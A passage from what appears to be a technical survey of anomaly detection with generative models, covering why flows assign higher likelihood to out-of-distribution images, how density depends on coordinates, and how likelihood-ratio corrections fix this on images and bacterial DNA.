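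| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the 3,072 pixel values, so the lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the classifier was trained on a large set of labelled photographs, so this result is little evidence of how a flow could find such features by itself. Diffusion models trained on classifier features improved similarly.

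### What the flow knows about content

A NeurIPS referee for *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) objected that the paper's images of early layers could not show what a whole flow does. The same flows generate recognisable faces, digits and clothes, so they must represent content somewhere. The referee suggested that an image's content might account for 20 bits and its pixel values for 20,000. A variation of one part in a thousand in the pixel statistics would then hide the content. The referee also pointed out that PNG, too, predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the error, which would help to explain why likelihood follows file size so closely.

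One of the paper's own experiments supports the objection. Kirichenko and colleagues used a RealNVP trained on faces to map images from other datasets to noise, then replaced the noise values in a central 10-by-10-pixel square with random ones. When they mapped the result back to an image, part of a face appeared in the square and the surroundings were almost unchanged. In the final version of the paper, they acknowledge that flows often produce samples whose content matches the training data, but leave open how flows do this.

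### Local structure in Glow's likelihood

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Zhou et al., 2020) measured how much of the likelihood depends on local detail. A crude score was computed by taking the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, then summing the log frequencies of these differences. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images had a correlation of more than 0.83 with Glow's. For a small Glow that treated each image as sixteen independent patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the correlation was more than 0.95.

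One experiment separated detail from content by mixing pairs of images. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. An image built from the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another looks much more like the picture that supplied the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the picture that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the picture that supplied the phases.

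These local patterns are largely the same in all photographs. A Glow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures, scored 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles. This was almost as good as the 3.40 scored by a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, which suits them to local patterns. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are adjacent, and trained both kinds of Glow on FashionMNIST. The AUROC for MNIST digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81, even though the fit became much worse, going from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. The fully connected version also had a quarter as many steps at each scale and left some of its layers untrained, so the improvement can't be attributed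 to removing convolution alone.

### The last scale alone

Glow processes an image at three scales. After each of the first two it sets aside half of the current values as noise and passes the other half on at a lower resolution. The last scale works on a grid of 4 × 4 positions and holds 768 of the 3,072 values. The log-likelihood is the sum of three contributions,

$$c_i(x) = \log p_Z(z_i) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|,$$

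where $h_{i-1}$ is the input to scale $i$, $y_i$ is its output, and $z_i$ is the part of the output that becomes noise.

The first two contributions vary much more between images, so they dominate the total. They are also the least specific to the training set. Across Glows trained on different data, the correlation between full likelihoods averaged 0.99, while the correlation between last contributions averaged only 0.26. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped $z_3$ between a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, the subjects of the two images also swapped.

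They therefore used $c_3$ alone as the score. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs by scale were:

| Anomalies | Full likelihood | First scale (16 × 16) | Second scale (8 × 8) | Last scale (4 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.929 |
| LSUN, photographs of scenes | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.565 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.600 |

A single Glow thus produces the inversion and also contains most of the information needed to detect the house numbers, which answers the referee's question about the early layers. CIFAR-100 remains hard to detect, so the last scale helps much less with anomalies close to the training data. The improvement also depends on how the anomalies differ from the training data. On MRI scans, where the anomalies were a different type of scan and not a different object, the method raised the AUROC only from 0.533 to 0.592.

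The last-scale score needs no second model at test time, but Schirrmeister and colleagues did train these Glows on extra data, the Tiny Images collection, before fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10. They also built a ratio of two flows, which removes the shared local structure in a different way.

### Why inversion is rare in tables

The columns of a table have no neighbours in the sense that pixels do. A patient's age and blood pressure may be related, but no general rule predicts one column from the next in every table. If shared local patterns cause the inversion, it should be less common in tabular data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained on one class from each of two particle-physics datasets, with 15 and 50 columns, and treated the other class as anomalous. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so there was no inversion.

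*Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood Rarely Appears in Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compared the likelihood of NICE with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular data sets in ADBench, a standard benchmark. NICE is a simple flow that changes volume by the same factor for every input. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, ahead of 0.836 for the next best detector. It ranked first or second on 40% of the data sets and ninth or lower on only 6%. For every method, Kim and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best average AUROC on these data sets, which a user without known anomalies could not do.

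A low AUROC can mean that a data set is hard, so they define failure by comparison with other detectors. The density model fails if more than a share $\beta$ of its rivals beat it and every rival that beats it leads by more than $\gamma$. No tabular data set met this definition for any $\beta$ from 8/13 to 1 and $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6. However, the test is very strict. If the flow had an AUROC of 0.06, twelve rivals had 0.90 and the thirteenth had 0.10, the case would not count as a failure, because the smallest lead is only 0.04. The average scores and ranks are better evidence that the likelihood works on tabular data.

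Kim and colleagues explain the result partly by dimension. They prove that if the columns are independent and the normal data's entropy exceeds that of the anomalies by more than the divergence between them, the anomalies' average advantage grows in proportion to the number of columns. Dimension therefore enlarges an inversion whose conditions already hold, but does not create one. To test this, they converted images into statistically independent components, kept fewer and fewer of them, and trained a fully connected RealNVP on the rest:

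| Training data | Anomalies | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

With fewer dimensions, the AUROC moved towards 0.5 from both sides. Reducing the dimension made the inversion milder but did not make the likelihood useful for detecting house numbers. Some property of tables other than their low dimension must therefore explain the good results on them.

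Their other explanation is that columns are less correlated in tables than in images. They measure this by dividing a data set's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of columns. Strong correlation leaves fewer independent directions, so it lowers the ratio. The ratio is about 0.003 for CIFAR-10 and 0.019 for MNIST, but 0.39 to 0.81 for the four tables they list as examples. Most of the tables on which the flow did not rank in the top two had ratios below 0.4.

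The ratio of intrinsic dimension to total dimension does not fully explain the flow's performance. Kim and colleagues also tested the flow on features that other networks had extracted from images and text, and it beat six deep detectors on nine of ten such datasets. The CIFAR-10 features have an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23 out of 1,000, a ratio of 0.023, which is close to MNIST's and far below those of the example tables. What the features represent therefore probably matters more than how strongly they correlate.

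A tabular format does not by itself prevent over-generalisation. Genomic data can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns, and Kim and colleagues exclude such data from their conclusion. For the widest table in ADBench, a set of internet advertisements with 1,555 columns, they first reduced the data to 500 components. Discarding a tenth of these components raised the flow's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.858, while a competing method's fell slightly.

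### Models without coupling layers

The experiment with image components also limits how much architecture can explain. Its RealNVP had no convolutions and its inputs had no neighbouring pixels, yet house numbers still received higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The plain Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 has no layers, and it also gave anomalies the higher likelihood. Convolutional flows are therefore not the only models that can exploit the regularities of photographs.

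Autoregressive models exploit them openly, since they predict each pixel from earlier ones. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built a PixelCNN that sees only the 24 nearest earlier pixels, within three rows and columns. Its samples look consistent from pixel to pixel but depict nothing. They compared it with a full PixelCNN, training both on CIFAR-10, and report these scores in bits per dimension:

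| Images scored | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Access to the wider image improved the score on CIFAR-10 by 0.13 bits per dimension and did not improve it on the house numbers. This helps detection, but the local model's gap of 1.12 bits between the two datasets is almost nine times as large. In models of FashionMNIST, widening the view from two pixels to five improved the score for clothing from 2.93 to 2.88 and worsened the score for digits from 1.48 to 1.51. What a model learns about distant pixels is apparently specific to its training set, while what it learns about adjacent pixels carries over to other datasets. Schirrmeister and colleagues found the same division between the scales of Glow, which has coupling layers, unlike the models here.

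The evidence for diffusion and flow matching is less direct. The flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues and the diffusion model of Ding and colleagues have no coupling layers, so masks and co-adaptation cannot cause their inversions. But removing noise from a pixel is easier when its surroundings are smooth, so local prediction remains a plausible explanation. A diffusion model restricted to small patches, as the local PixelCNN is, would test this explanation.

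In experiments by Lu and colleagues, Glow ranked images partly by simplicity even before training, while iGPT and PixelCNN++ learned to do so from photographs. Changing the architecture can therefore remove a built-in bias toward smooth images, but the new model may learn the same bias from its training data.

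## What a density can and cannot say about an input's origin

Better architectures, more data and complexity corrections are all meant to fix errors in the model or its score. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even if a model gave every input its true density, a low density would not identify an anomaly, because an input's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it.

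### Reordering densities with a change of coordinates

A density is probability per unit of volume, and the choice of coordinates determines how large a given region is. If $z = f(x)$ for an invertible function $f$, the change-of-variables formula that flows use gives

$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

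Take inputs between 0 and 1 with density $p(x) = 2x$. Describing them by $z = x^2$ divides the density by the slope $2x$, which gives 1 everywhere. Describing them by $z = x^4$ divides it by $4x^3$, which gives $1/(2x^2)$ and reverses the order:

| Input $x$ | Density in $x$ | Density in $x^2$ | Density in $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

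A detector that rejects the least dense 5% of normal inputs would reject those with $x$ below 0.22 if it used the density of $x$, and those with $x$ above 0.97 if it used the density of $x^4$. With $x^2$, all inputs would have the same density, so the detector could not rank them. All three descriptions contain the same information, and all the densities are exact. The ranking changes only when a change of description stretches some regions more than others. Converting brightness from a scale of 0 to 255 to a scale of 0 to 1 multiplies every density by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

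Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can produce almost any ranking this way. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, and suppose the true density is positive everywhere. Keep all the coordinates except the last, and replace that one with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The slope of the new coordinate is $p/s$, so dividing $p$ by that slope gives the density $s$. In the example above, choosing $s(x) = 1/(2x^2)$ gives $z = x^4$.

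Typicality tests have the same weakness. In coordinates where the density is constant, every input has exactly the average log-density, so every input passes. Under mild conditions, we can construct such coordinates by replacing each of an input's values with the share of normal inputs that have a lower value there, among those that match the input on all earlier coordinates.

A second proof covers the case where the shape of the distribution is fixed in advance. In two or more dimensions, some continuous, invertible map leaves the whole distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of any two chosen points. For a uniform distribution on a square, the map can rotate a disc centred midway between the points. The rotation is a half turn at the two points, which swaps them, and decreases to zero at the edge of the disc. It preserves area, so the distribution stays uniform. For other distributions,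 the proof converts them to a uniform one, applies the rotation, and converts them back.

Two flows could both turn the same data into a perfect standard Gaussian yet differ in which of two images they place nearer the centre. Both would assign each image the same density in pixel space, but an image's position in noise space would not establish whether it is normal.

### A principle of invariance and its critics

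Le Lan and Dinh conclude from these results that density scoring violates a reasonable requirement. They propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same result under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They compare this to classification, where an ideal classifier would label a photograph of a cat correctly in any file format. They argue that whether an object is anomalous should likewise depend on the object and not on how someone recorded it.

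Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected the paper, mainly because they did not accept this principle. In a later commentary, TransferLab, a group at the German organisation appliedAI, agrees with the reviewers and illustrates the problem with an example. The state of a particle is a number between 0 and 1. All states are equally common except in one short interval, where they are half as common, and scientists want to find that interval. They cannot measure a state directly and can only compare two particles, so for each particle they record the share of others with a lower state. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 wherever the interval lies, so no method can use them to find it.

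A detector that satisfied the principle would have to give the equivalent answer if the scientists could measure the states directly. It would therefore fail in that case too, although a simple histogram would reveal the interval. TransferLab shows that an invariant method that learns only from normal data amounts to a rule fixed without using any data, such as always rejecting the lowest 5% of values. This seems a decisive objection to requiring such methods to satisfy the principle. But it does not justify density scoring, because the histogram works only if the scientists know that states are the right coordinates.

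Zhang and colleagues instead object that no change of coordinates can raise the density at an anomaly above that at a normal input if the true density at the anomaly is exactly zero. Le Lan and Dinh, who assume a positive density everywhere, reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to photographs or house numbers would make the two distributions overlap. They are correct, but the overlap could be extremely small. To reverse a density ratio of a billion, a change of coordinates must stretch the space around one input a billion times more than around the other, which no ordinary file format does.

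### Natural coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh accept that, in practice, nobody stores data in coordinates designed to defeat a detector, but they point out that the usual coordinates result from choices made for other purposes. Camera makers tune their sensors to particular tasks, and dataset builders shrink the images.

For example, image files commonly store brightness as a value $v$, where the light's intensity is roughly $v^{2.2}$. Using intensity as the coordinate instead would divide the density by $2.2\,v^{1.2}$ for every value in the image. If one image's stored values were half another's, its log-likelihood would rise by 1.2 bits per dimension relative to the other's, which is more than the 1.075 that separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow. Those two datasets have about the same average brightness, so the change probably would not remove their inversion, but it would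 reorder dark and bright pictures within each dataset. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) makes the same point about colour. Converting an image's red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changes its likelihood and can change whether a detector flags it.

Particle physics has a clearer case, because researchers there routinely use both of two coordinate systems. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, studied simulated collisions that each produce two jets, or sprays of particles. Some physicists describe the jets by their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and others by the logarithms of those masses. The densities are related by

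$$\tilde p(\log m_1, \log m_2) = p(m_1, m_2)\,m_1 m_2,$$

so taking logarithms favours heavy jets. Kasieczka and colleagues fitted a flow in each system and selected the 1% of ordinary collisions with the lowest density. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. Some of the disagreement may arise because a flow fits one description better than the other, but the formula alone guarantees that the rankings differ. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) calls this dependence an inherent limitation of all outlier detection that looks for regions of low density.

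Even with the usual colour values and a perfect density, the ranking can contradict what people see. Le Lan and Dinh generated pixels in three groups. Nearly all were close to black, spread over a cube ten brightness steps wide. About one in a thousand was white, and one in ten thousand was a dark grey just beyond the blacks. The white and grey groups each lay within a cube one step wide. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but its reported densities require 1/1001.) The black cube has a thousand times the volume of the white one and holds about a thousand times as many pixels, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001. People would see the white pixels as the obvious anomalies, but a density threshold would flag only the grey. That choice is defensible, since the grey is rarer, but the white pixels stand out because they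 are far from all the others, and density does not measure that distance.

The argument from coordinates cannot explain every inversion. PixelCNN also produced one, but its scores are probabilities rather than densities, and relabelling the pixel values does not change them. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proofs do not carry over directly to discrete inputs. For these inputs, the arbitrary choice is how finely to divide them, since merging several shades into one adds their probabilities.

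### No detector works against every anomaly

Zhang and colleagues prove that no score computed from a single input works against every OOD distribution, even if the score uses the true density of normal inputs. As long as many different inputs share the same score, there is an OOD distribution against which the score does no better than guessing.

The proof constructs this distribution by moving probability between inputs with equal scores, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Anomalies and normal inputs then have the same score distribution, so every threshold rejects the same share of both, and the AUROC is 0.5.

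Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proof with a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where the density depends only on the distance from the centre. They create each anomaly by drawing a normal point and moving it to the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$ without changing its distance from the centre. The point (3, 4), for example, moves to about (3.54, 3.54). All the anomalies now lie on one line, where a normal point would practically never fall, but their densities are distributed exactly like those of normal points. A typicality test also fails, because it uses only the density.

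A detector that checked whether the two coordinates were equal would catch all these anomalies but fail against others. Under the theorem, any particular kind of anomaly may still be detectable, but a detector can be good only relative to an assumption about which anomalies will occur. A benchmark result therefore holds for the anomalies in that benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues find it plausible that the distributions of photographs and house numbers have disjoint supports. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this condition is not enough, in general, to learn a detector from normal data, however much one collects. Any finite sample is compatible with many boundaries between normal and anomalous inputs.

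Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance $\tau$ separates normal inputs from anomalies. The detector can then accept every point within $\tau$ of a training example, since no anomaly can be that close, and reject everything else. It rejects fewer normal inputs as the training set grows. If the normal inputs also fit within a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also learnable if the two groups have disjoint supports and there is a limit on how abruptly the density of either group can change.

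Both kinds of assumption refer to distances, so they too depend on the coordinates. A change of coordinates that narrows the gap between the groups makes $\tau$ smaller. The detector for separated groups uses only the distance to the nearest training example, not the density.

### When density is the best possible score

Under one assumption about the anomalies, density is the right score. Järve and colleagues start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. If normal inputs have density $p_{\text{in}}$ and anomalies have density $p_{\text{out}}$, the ratio

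$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

catches the most anomalies at every rate of false alarms. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also notes, this ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. If the anomalies are uniform, with the same density $c$ wherever normal inputs occur, then $r(x) = c/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Ranking inputs from low to high density is then the same as ranking them from high to low ratio, so density is optimal. Bishop had already justified the density threshold in this way in 1994, and Järve and colleagues extended the argument to the ranking as a whole.

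Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary for density to give the best ranking. It is enough that the ratio depends only on $p_{\text{in}}$ and falls as $p_{\text{in}}$ rises. This holds when normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian and anomalies follow a wider one with the same centre. It fails for the narrower anomalies in the earlier Gaussian example, where ranking by low density gives the worst possible order.

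The word "uniform" also has no meaning without a choice of coordinates. For normal inputs with density $2x$, the anomalies could be uniform in any of the three descriptions used earlier:

| Anomalies uniform in | Best detector | Its AUROC | AUROC of the density in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Flag small values | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| $x^2$ | None, since the groups are identical | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $x^4$ | Flag large values | 0.67 | 0.33 |

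Images drawn uniformly in pixel coordinates look like static. The theorem therefore guarantees that a perfect density is the best possible detector of random pixels, which Glow already rejects easily, but not of photographs of other subjects. TransferLab lists the looser assumptions that usually justify density scoring: anomalies should be rare, overlap little with normal data and not concentrate in one place. Sets of simple images violate the last assumption. Valdenegro-Toro describes density estimation as the best method in theory, which is correct if anomalies have zero density or are uniformly distributed, but not in general.

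Järve and colleagues are aware that density depends on the coordinates. They suggest that some transformation can always make the anomalies uniform, and leave the question to future work. The construction that Le Lan and Dinh use to flatten a distribution supplies such a transformation, at least when the density of the anomalies is positive everywhere. Applied to the anomalies, it stretches space by a factor of $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ at each point, so the density of normal inputs in the new coordinates is

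$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Scoring by density in the ideal coordinates is therefore the same as scoring by a likelihood ratio. Finding those coordinates and computing the ratio both require knowing the distribution of the anomalies.

### The density of the anomalies

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reaches the ratio from the question a user wants answered, which is how probable it is that an input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule,

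$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x) \propto \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}.$$

Strictly, the denominator is the density of all inputs, including anomalies, but dividing by the density of normal inputs alone gives the same ranking. A density model estimates only the denominator, so $p(x)$ alone does not determine whether the ratio is high or low.

In the paper's example, normal inputs and anomalies come from Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2 respectively. The exact density of normal inputs ranks points by their distance from 0, so −2 and 2 rank as equally suspicious. The ratio of the anomaly density to the normal density is $e^{2x-2}$, which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so an input of 2 is probably an anomaly and an input of −2 almost certainly is not.

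To find the AUROCs, let $X$ be a random inlier and $Y$ a random anomaly. The ratio ranks the pair correctly when $Y > X$. The difference $Y - X$ has mean 2 and variance 2, so this happens with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt2) = \Phi(\sqrt2) \approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. The density ranks the pair correctly when $|Y| > |X|$, which means that $Y - X$ and $Y + X$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and have the same distribution, so the probability is

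$$0.921^2 + 0.079^2 \approx 0.855.$$

The density is already exact, so only a worse model of the normal inputs can close this gap. A model that wrongly places the mean at −1 ranks points by their distance from −1, which raises the AUROC to 0.919. As the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC approaches 0.921 while the KL divergence from the true distribution grows without limit. But the gain depends on where the anomalies are. If they had mean −2, the model centred at −1 would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

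The ratio of two densities also stays the same when the coordinates change, because the change divides both densities by the same factor. Kasieczka and colleagues tested this in two dimensions, with normal inputs from a standard Gaussian and anomalies whose mean was 1. A flow and an autoencoder, trained only on normal inputs, detected the anomalies reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed when each coordinate was replaced by its cumulative probability, which makes the normal inputs uniform. After the change $z = \tanh(x+2)$, they ranked the anomalies as less anomalous than the normal inputs. A classifier trained to distinguish normal data from a mixture with 10% anomalies did equally well in all three coordinate systems, because its output rises with the density ratio.

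The invariance holds only if both densities describe fixed distributions. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* warns that practical methods often lose this invariance when they construct the second distribution. If a method constructs it by replacing some pixels with uniform random values, the result again depends on the coordinates in which those values are uniform.

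### Better density models that detect worse

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also tests whether a better fit to normal data improves detection. In one experiment, the density model was a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, over features of ImageNet photographs from a ResNet-50 classifier. The Gaussians' widths and correlations came from the training data. The anomalies were ImageNet-OOD, pictures from a larger version of ImageNet that show none of the thousand training classes. Making the Gaussians rounder in steps worsened the fit. Each step lowered the likelihood of normal test data but improved the detection of anomalies.

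In a second experiment, RealNVP flows of various sizes were trained on CelebA faces and tested with CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihoods to faces were also poor at detecting anomalies. Beyond a certain point, however, flows with higher likelihoods had lower AUROC.

The third experiment used the Diffusion Transformer, a much more capable image generator trained on ImageNet. Its anomaly score was the diffusion loss, the error in removing added noise, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The reconstructions suggest why this score failed to flag images of textures as anomalies. The network often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had not been trained on the texture dataset, so their loss was low.

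These experiments all use imperfect density models. A mixture of Gaussians is a crude model of classifier features whatever its widths, the flows have the architectural biases described earlier, and the diffusion loss is not an exact likelihood. The experiments show that the likelihood of normal test data is a poor guide for choosing a detector. The example with two Gaussians is enough to establish mathematically that even a perfect density can fall short.

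A density can also be too detailed for its purpose. One example in the paper is a collection of pictures with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and all breeds within a species are equally common, each dog breed accounts for 1 picture in 2,000 and each cat breed for 1 in 20. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would make every dog look a hundred times more anomalous than any cat. This difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to detect other animals, and a model of the two species would work better for that user than a model of the breeds. Which details to ignore depends on what the user counts as an anomaly, and that cannot be determined from normal data alone.

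Examples of anomalies can supply the missing information, but only about anomalies like them. In another of the paper's experiments, a classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

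## Likelihood-ratio corrections

A density threshold is the best test if anomalies are uniformly distributed, but real anomalies rarely are. A likelihood ratio replaces the uniform distribution with a second density model. It divides an input's density under one model by its density under the other.

### Why the ratio is the best test

Suppose we know how normal inputs and anomalies are distributed and can afford to reject 5% of normal inputs. We want to spend that 5% where it catches the most anomalies. In this example there are four kinds of input:

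| Kind of input | Share of normal inputs | Share of anomalies | Ratio of anomalies to normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| B | 5% | 70% | 14 |
| C | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |
| D | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |

A detector that starts by rejecting the rarest normal inputs reaches a 5% false-alarm rate after rejecting C and D, and catches 10% of the anomalies. Rejecting B instead causes the same number of false alarms and catches 70% of the anomalies.

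The Neyman–Pearson lemma generalises this. Let $R$ be the region where the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and let $R'$ be any other region with the same share of normal inputs. Outside their overlap, both regions contain the same share $m$ of normal inputs. The part of $R$ outside $R'$ contains at least a share $\tau m$ of the anomalies, because the ratio is above $\tau$ everywhere in it. The part of $R'$ outside $R$ contains at most $\tau m$, because the ratio there is at most $\tau$. Rejecting $R$ therefore catches at least as many anomalies as rejecting $R'$. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* adds that the same ratio is optimal whether a user caps one kind of error or weighs the two kinds against each other, and that only the threshold differs.

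A change of coordinates also leaves the ratio unchanged, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. In the earlier example, where normal data have density $2x$, switching to $x^4$ reversed the density ranking. If anomalies are uniform in $x$, the ratio of anomaly density to normal density is $1/(2x)$. In the new coordinate, the anomaly density is $1/(4x^3)$ and the normal density is $1/(2x^2)$, so the ratio is still $1/(2x)$.

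Because $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, practical methods substitute another distribution. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this substitute an OOD proxy and treat plain likelihood as the case where the proxy is uniform. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem trace the use of ratios for novelty detection to Bishop's 1994 paper.

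### A background model trained on corrupted inputs

The best-known substitute comes from Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assume that each input has a background part $x_B$, which follows general statistics, and a semantic part $x_S$, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. In a picture of a shirt, the black surround is background and the shirt is semantic. In a text, very common words are background. If the two parts are independent, the density factorises:

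$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S).$$

The background factor can dominate the product, so an anomaly with a very predictable background may have a high density whatever else it contains. Ideally a detector would use only $p(x_S)$, but nobody labels which pixels belong to which part. Ren and colleagues instead train a second model, with parameters $\theta_0$, that learns the background but little of the semantic content. Their score is

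$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}.$$

The model of normal data is now in the numerator, so a low score indicates an anomaly.

The score depends on two assumptions. Both models must describe the background equally well, so that $p_\theta(x_B) \approx p_{\theta_0}(x_B)$, and the main model must be more sharply concentrated on the semantic patterns of the training data. The background terms then cancel, leaving

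$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S).$$

Ren and colleagues train the background model on corrupted inputs, in which each symbol, such as a brightness value or a DNA letter, has a probability $\mu$ of being swapped for a random one. With $\mu = 0.1$, two neighbouring symbols are both left intact 81% of the time, but a pattern of 20 symbols is left intact only 12% of the time. The corruption therefore mostly preserves short-range statistics while disrupting most longer patterns. The background model has the same architecture as the main one, with an optional penalty on large weights. Ren and colleagues report that rates of 10% to 20% worked well in most experiments, though they usually selected 30% for FashionMNIST.

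In an invented example, the main and background models both need 0.2 bits for each black pixel around an object. A picture of a shirt has 400 black pixels and 384 shirt pixels, which take 5 bits each under the main model and 6 under the background model. A picture of a digit has 634 black pixels and 150 stroke pixels, which take 6.5 bits each under both models. The main model needs 2,000 bits for the shirt and about 1,100 for the digit, so the digit has the higher likelihood. But the bits for the black pixels cancel in the log ratio, which is 384 bits for the shirt and zero for the digit.

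### Results on images and bacterial DNA

Ren and colleagues tested the ratio on images with PixelCNN++ and on DNA with an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts each letter from those before it. The table gives AUROCs. Where they tried the ratio both with and without the weight penalty, the table gives the better result. The last column gives the best of the classifier-based scores they compared, most of which use class labels.

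| Training data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Best classifier-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.946 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.697 |

In both image comparisons where anomalies had received higher likelihood than in-distribution data, the likelihood ratio reversed the ranking. On CIFAR-10 it performed about as well as the best classifier-based score, given its standard error of 0.032 over ten training runs.

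The clothing images support the background explanation. Under the FashionMNIST model, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.85. Dividing by the background model's likelihood left most digits with log ratios close to zero and most clothing images with positive ones. The clothing images with the lowest ratios showed rare designs, such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes, so unusual inliers still rank as suspicious.

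The DNA experiment is closer to a practical use. A classifier that identifies bacteria in a blood sample will receive sequences from species that nobody has catalogued, and Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. They separated inliers from anomalies by date of discovery, using ten genera known before 2011 as normal data, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 for tuning, and 60 discovered after that as test anomalies. Each input to the models was a DNA fragment of 250 letters.

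The main confounder was GC-content, the share of letters in a sequence that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and related bacteria tend to have similar values. The LSTM's likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, so an unfamiliar sequence could receive a high likelihood just because its GC-content was high. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content but still made many errors. At a threshold that classified 80% of one group correctly, the ratio misclassified 47% of the other, compared with 66% for the likelihood.

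Ren and colleagues also measured the genetic distance from each unfamiliar genus to the nearest training genus and found that closer genera were harder to detect. The correlation between distance and the ratio's AUROC was 0.57, so distance accounts for about a third of the variation between genera. The AUROC of an ensemble of 20 classifiers depended less on distance (correlation 0.28) but was generally lower. The DNA likelihood was higher for familiar genera on average, but its AUROC was only 0.626 because the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar genera overlapped heavily, which is the usual problem with anomalies near the training data. The ratio reduced this overlap much less than it reduced the inversions in the image experiments.

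### The edge of the square

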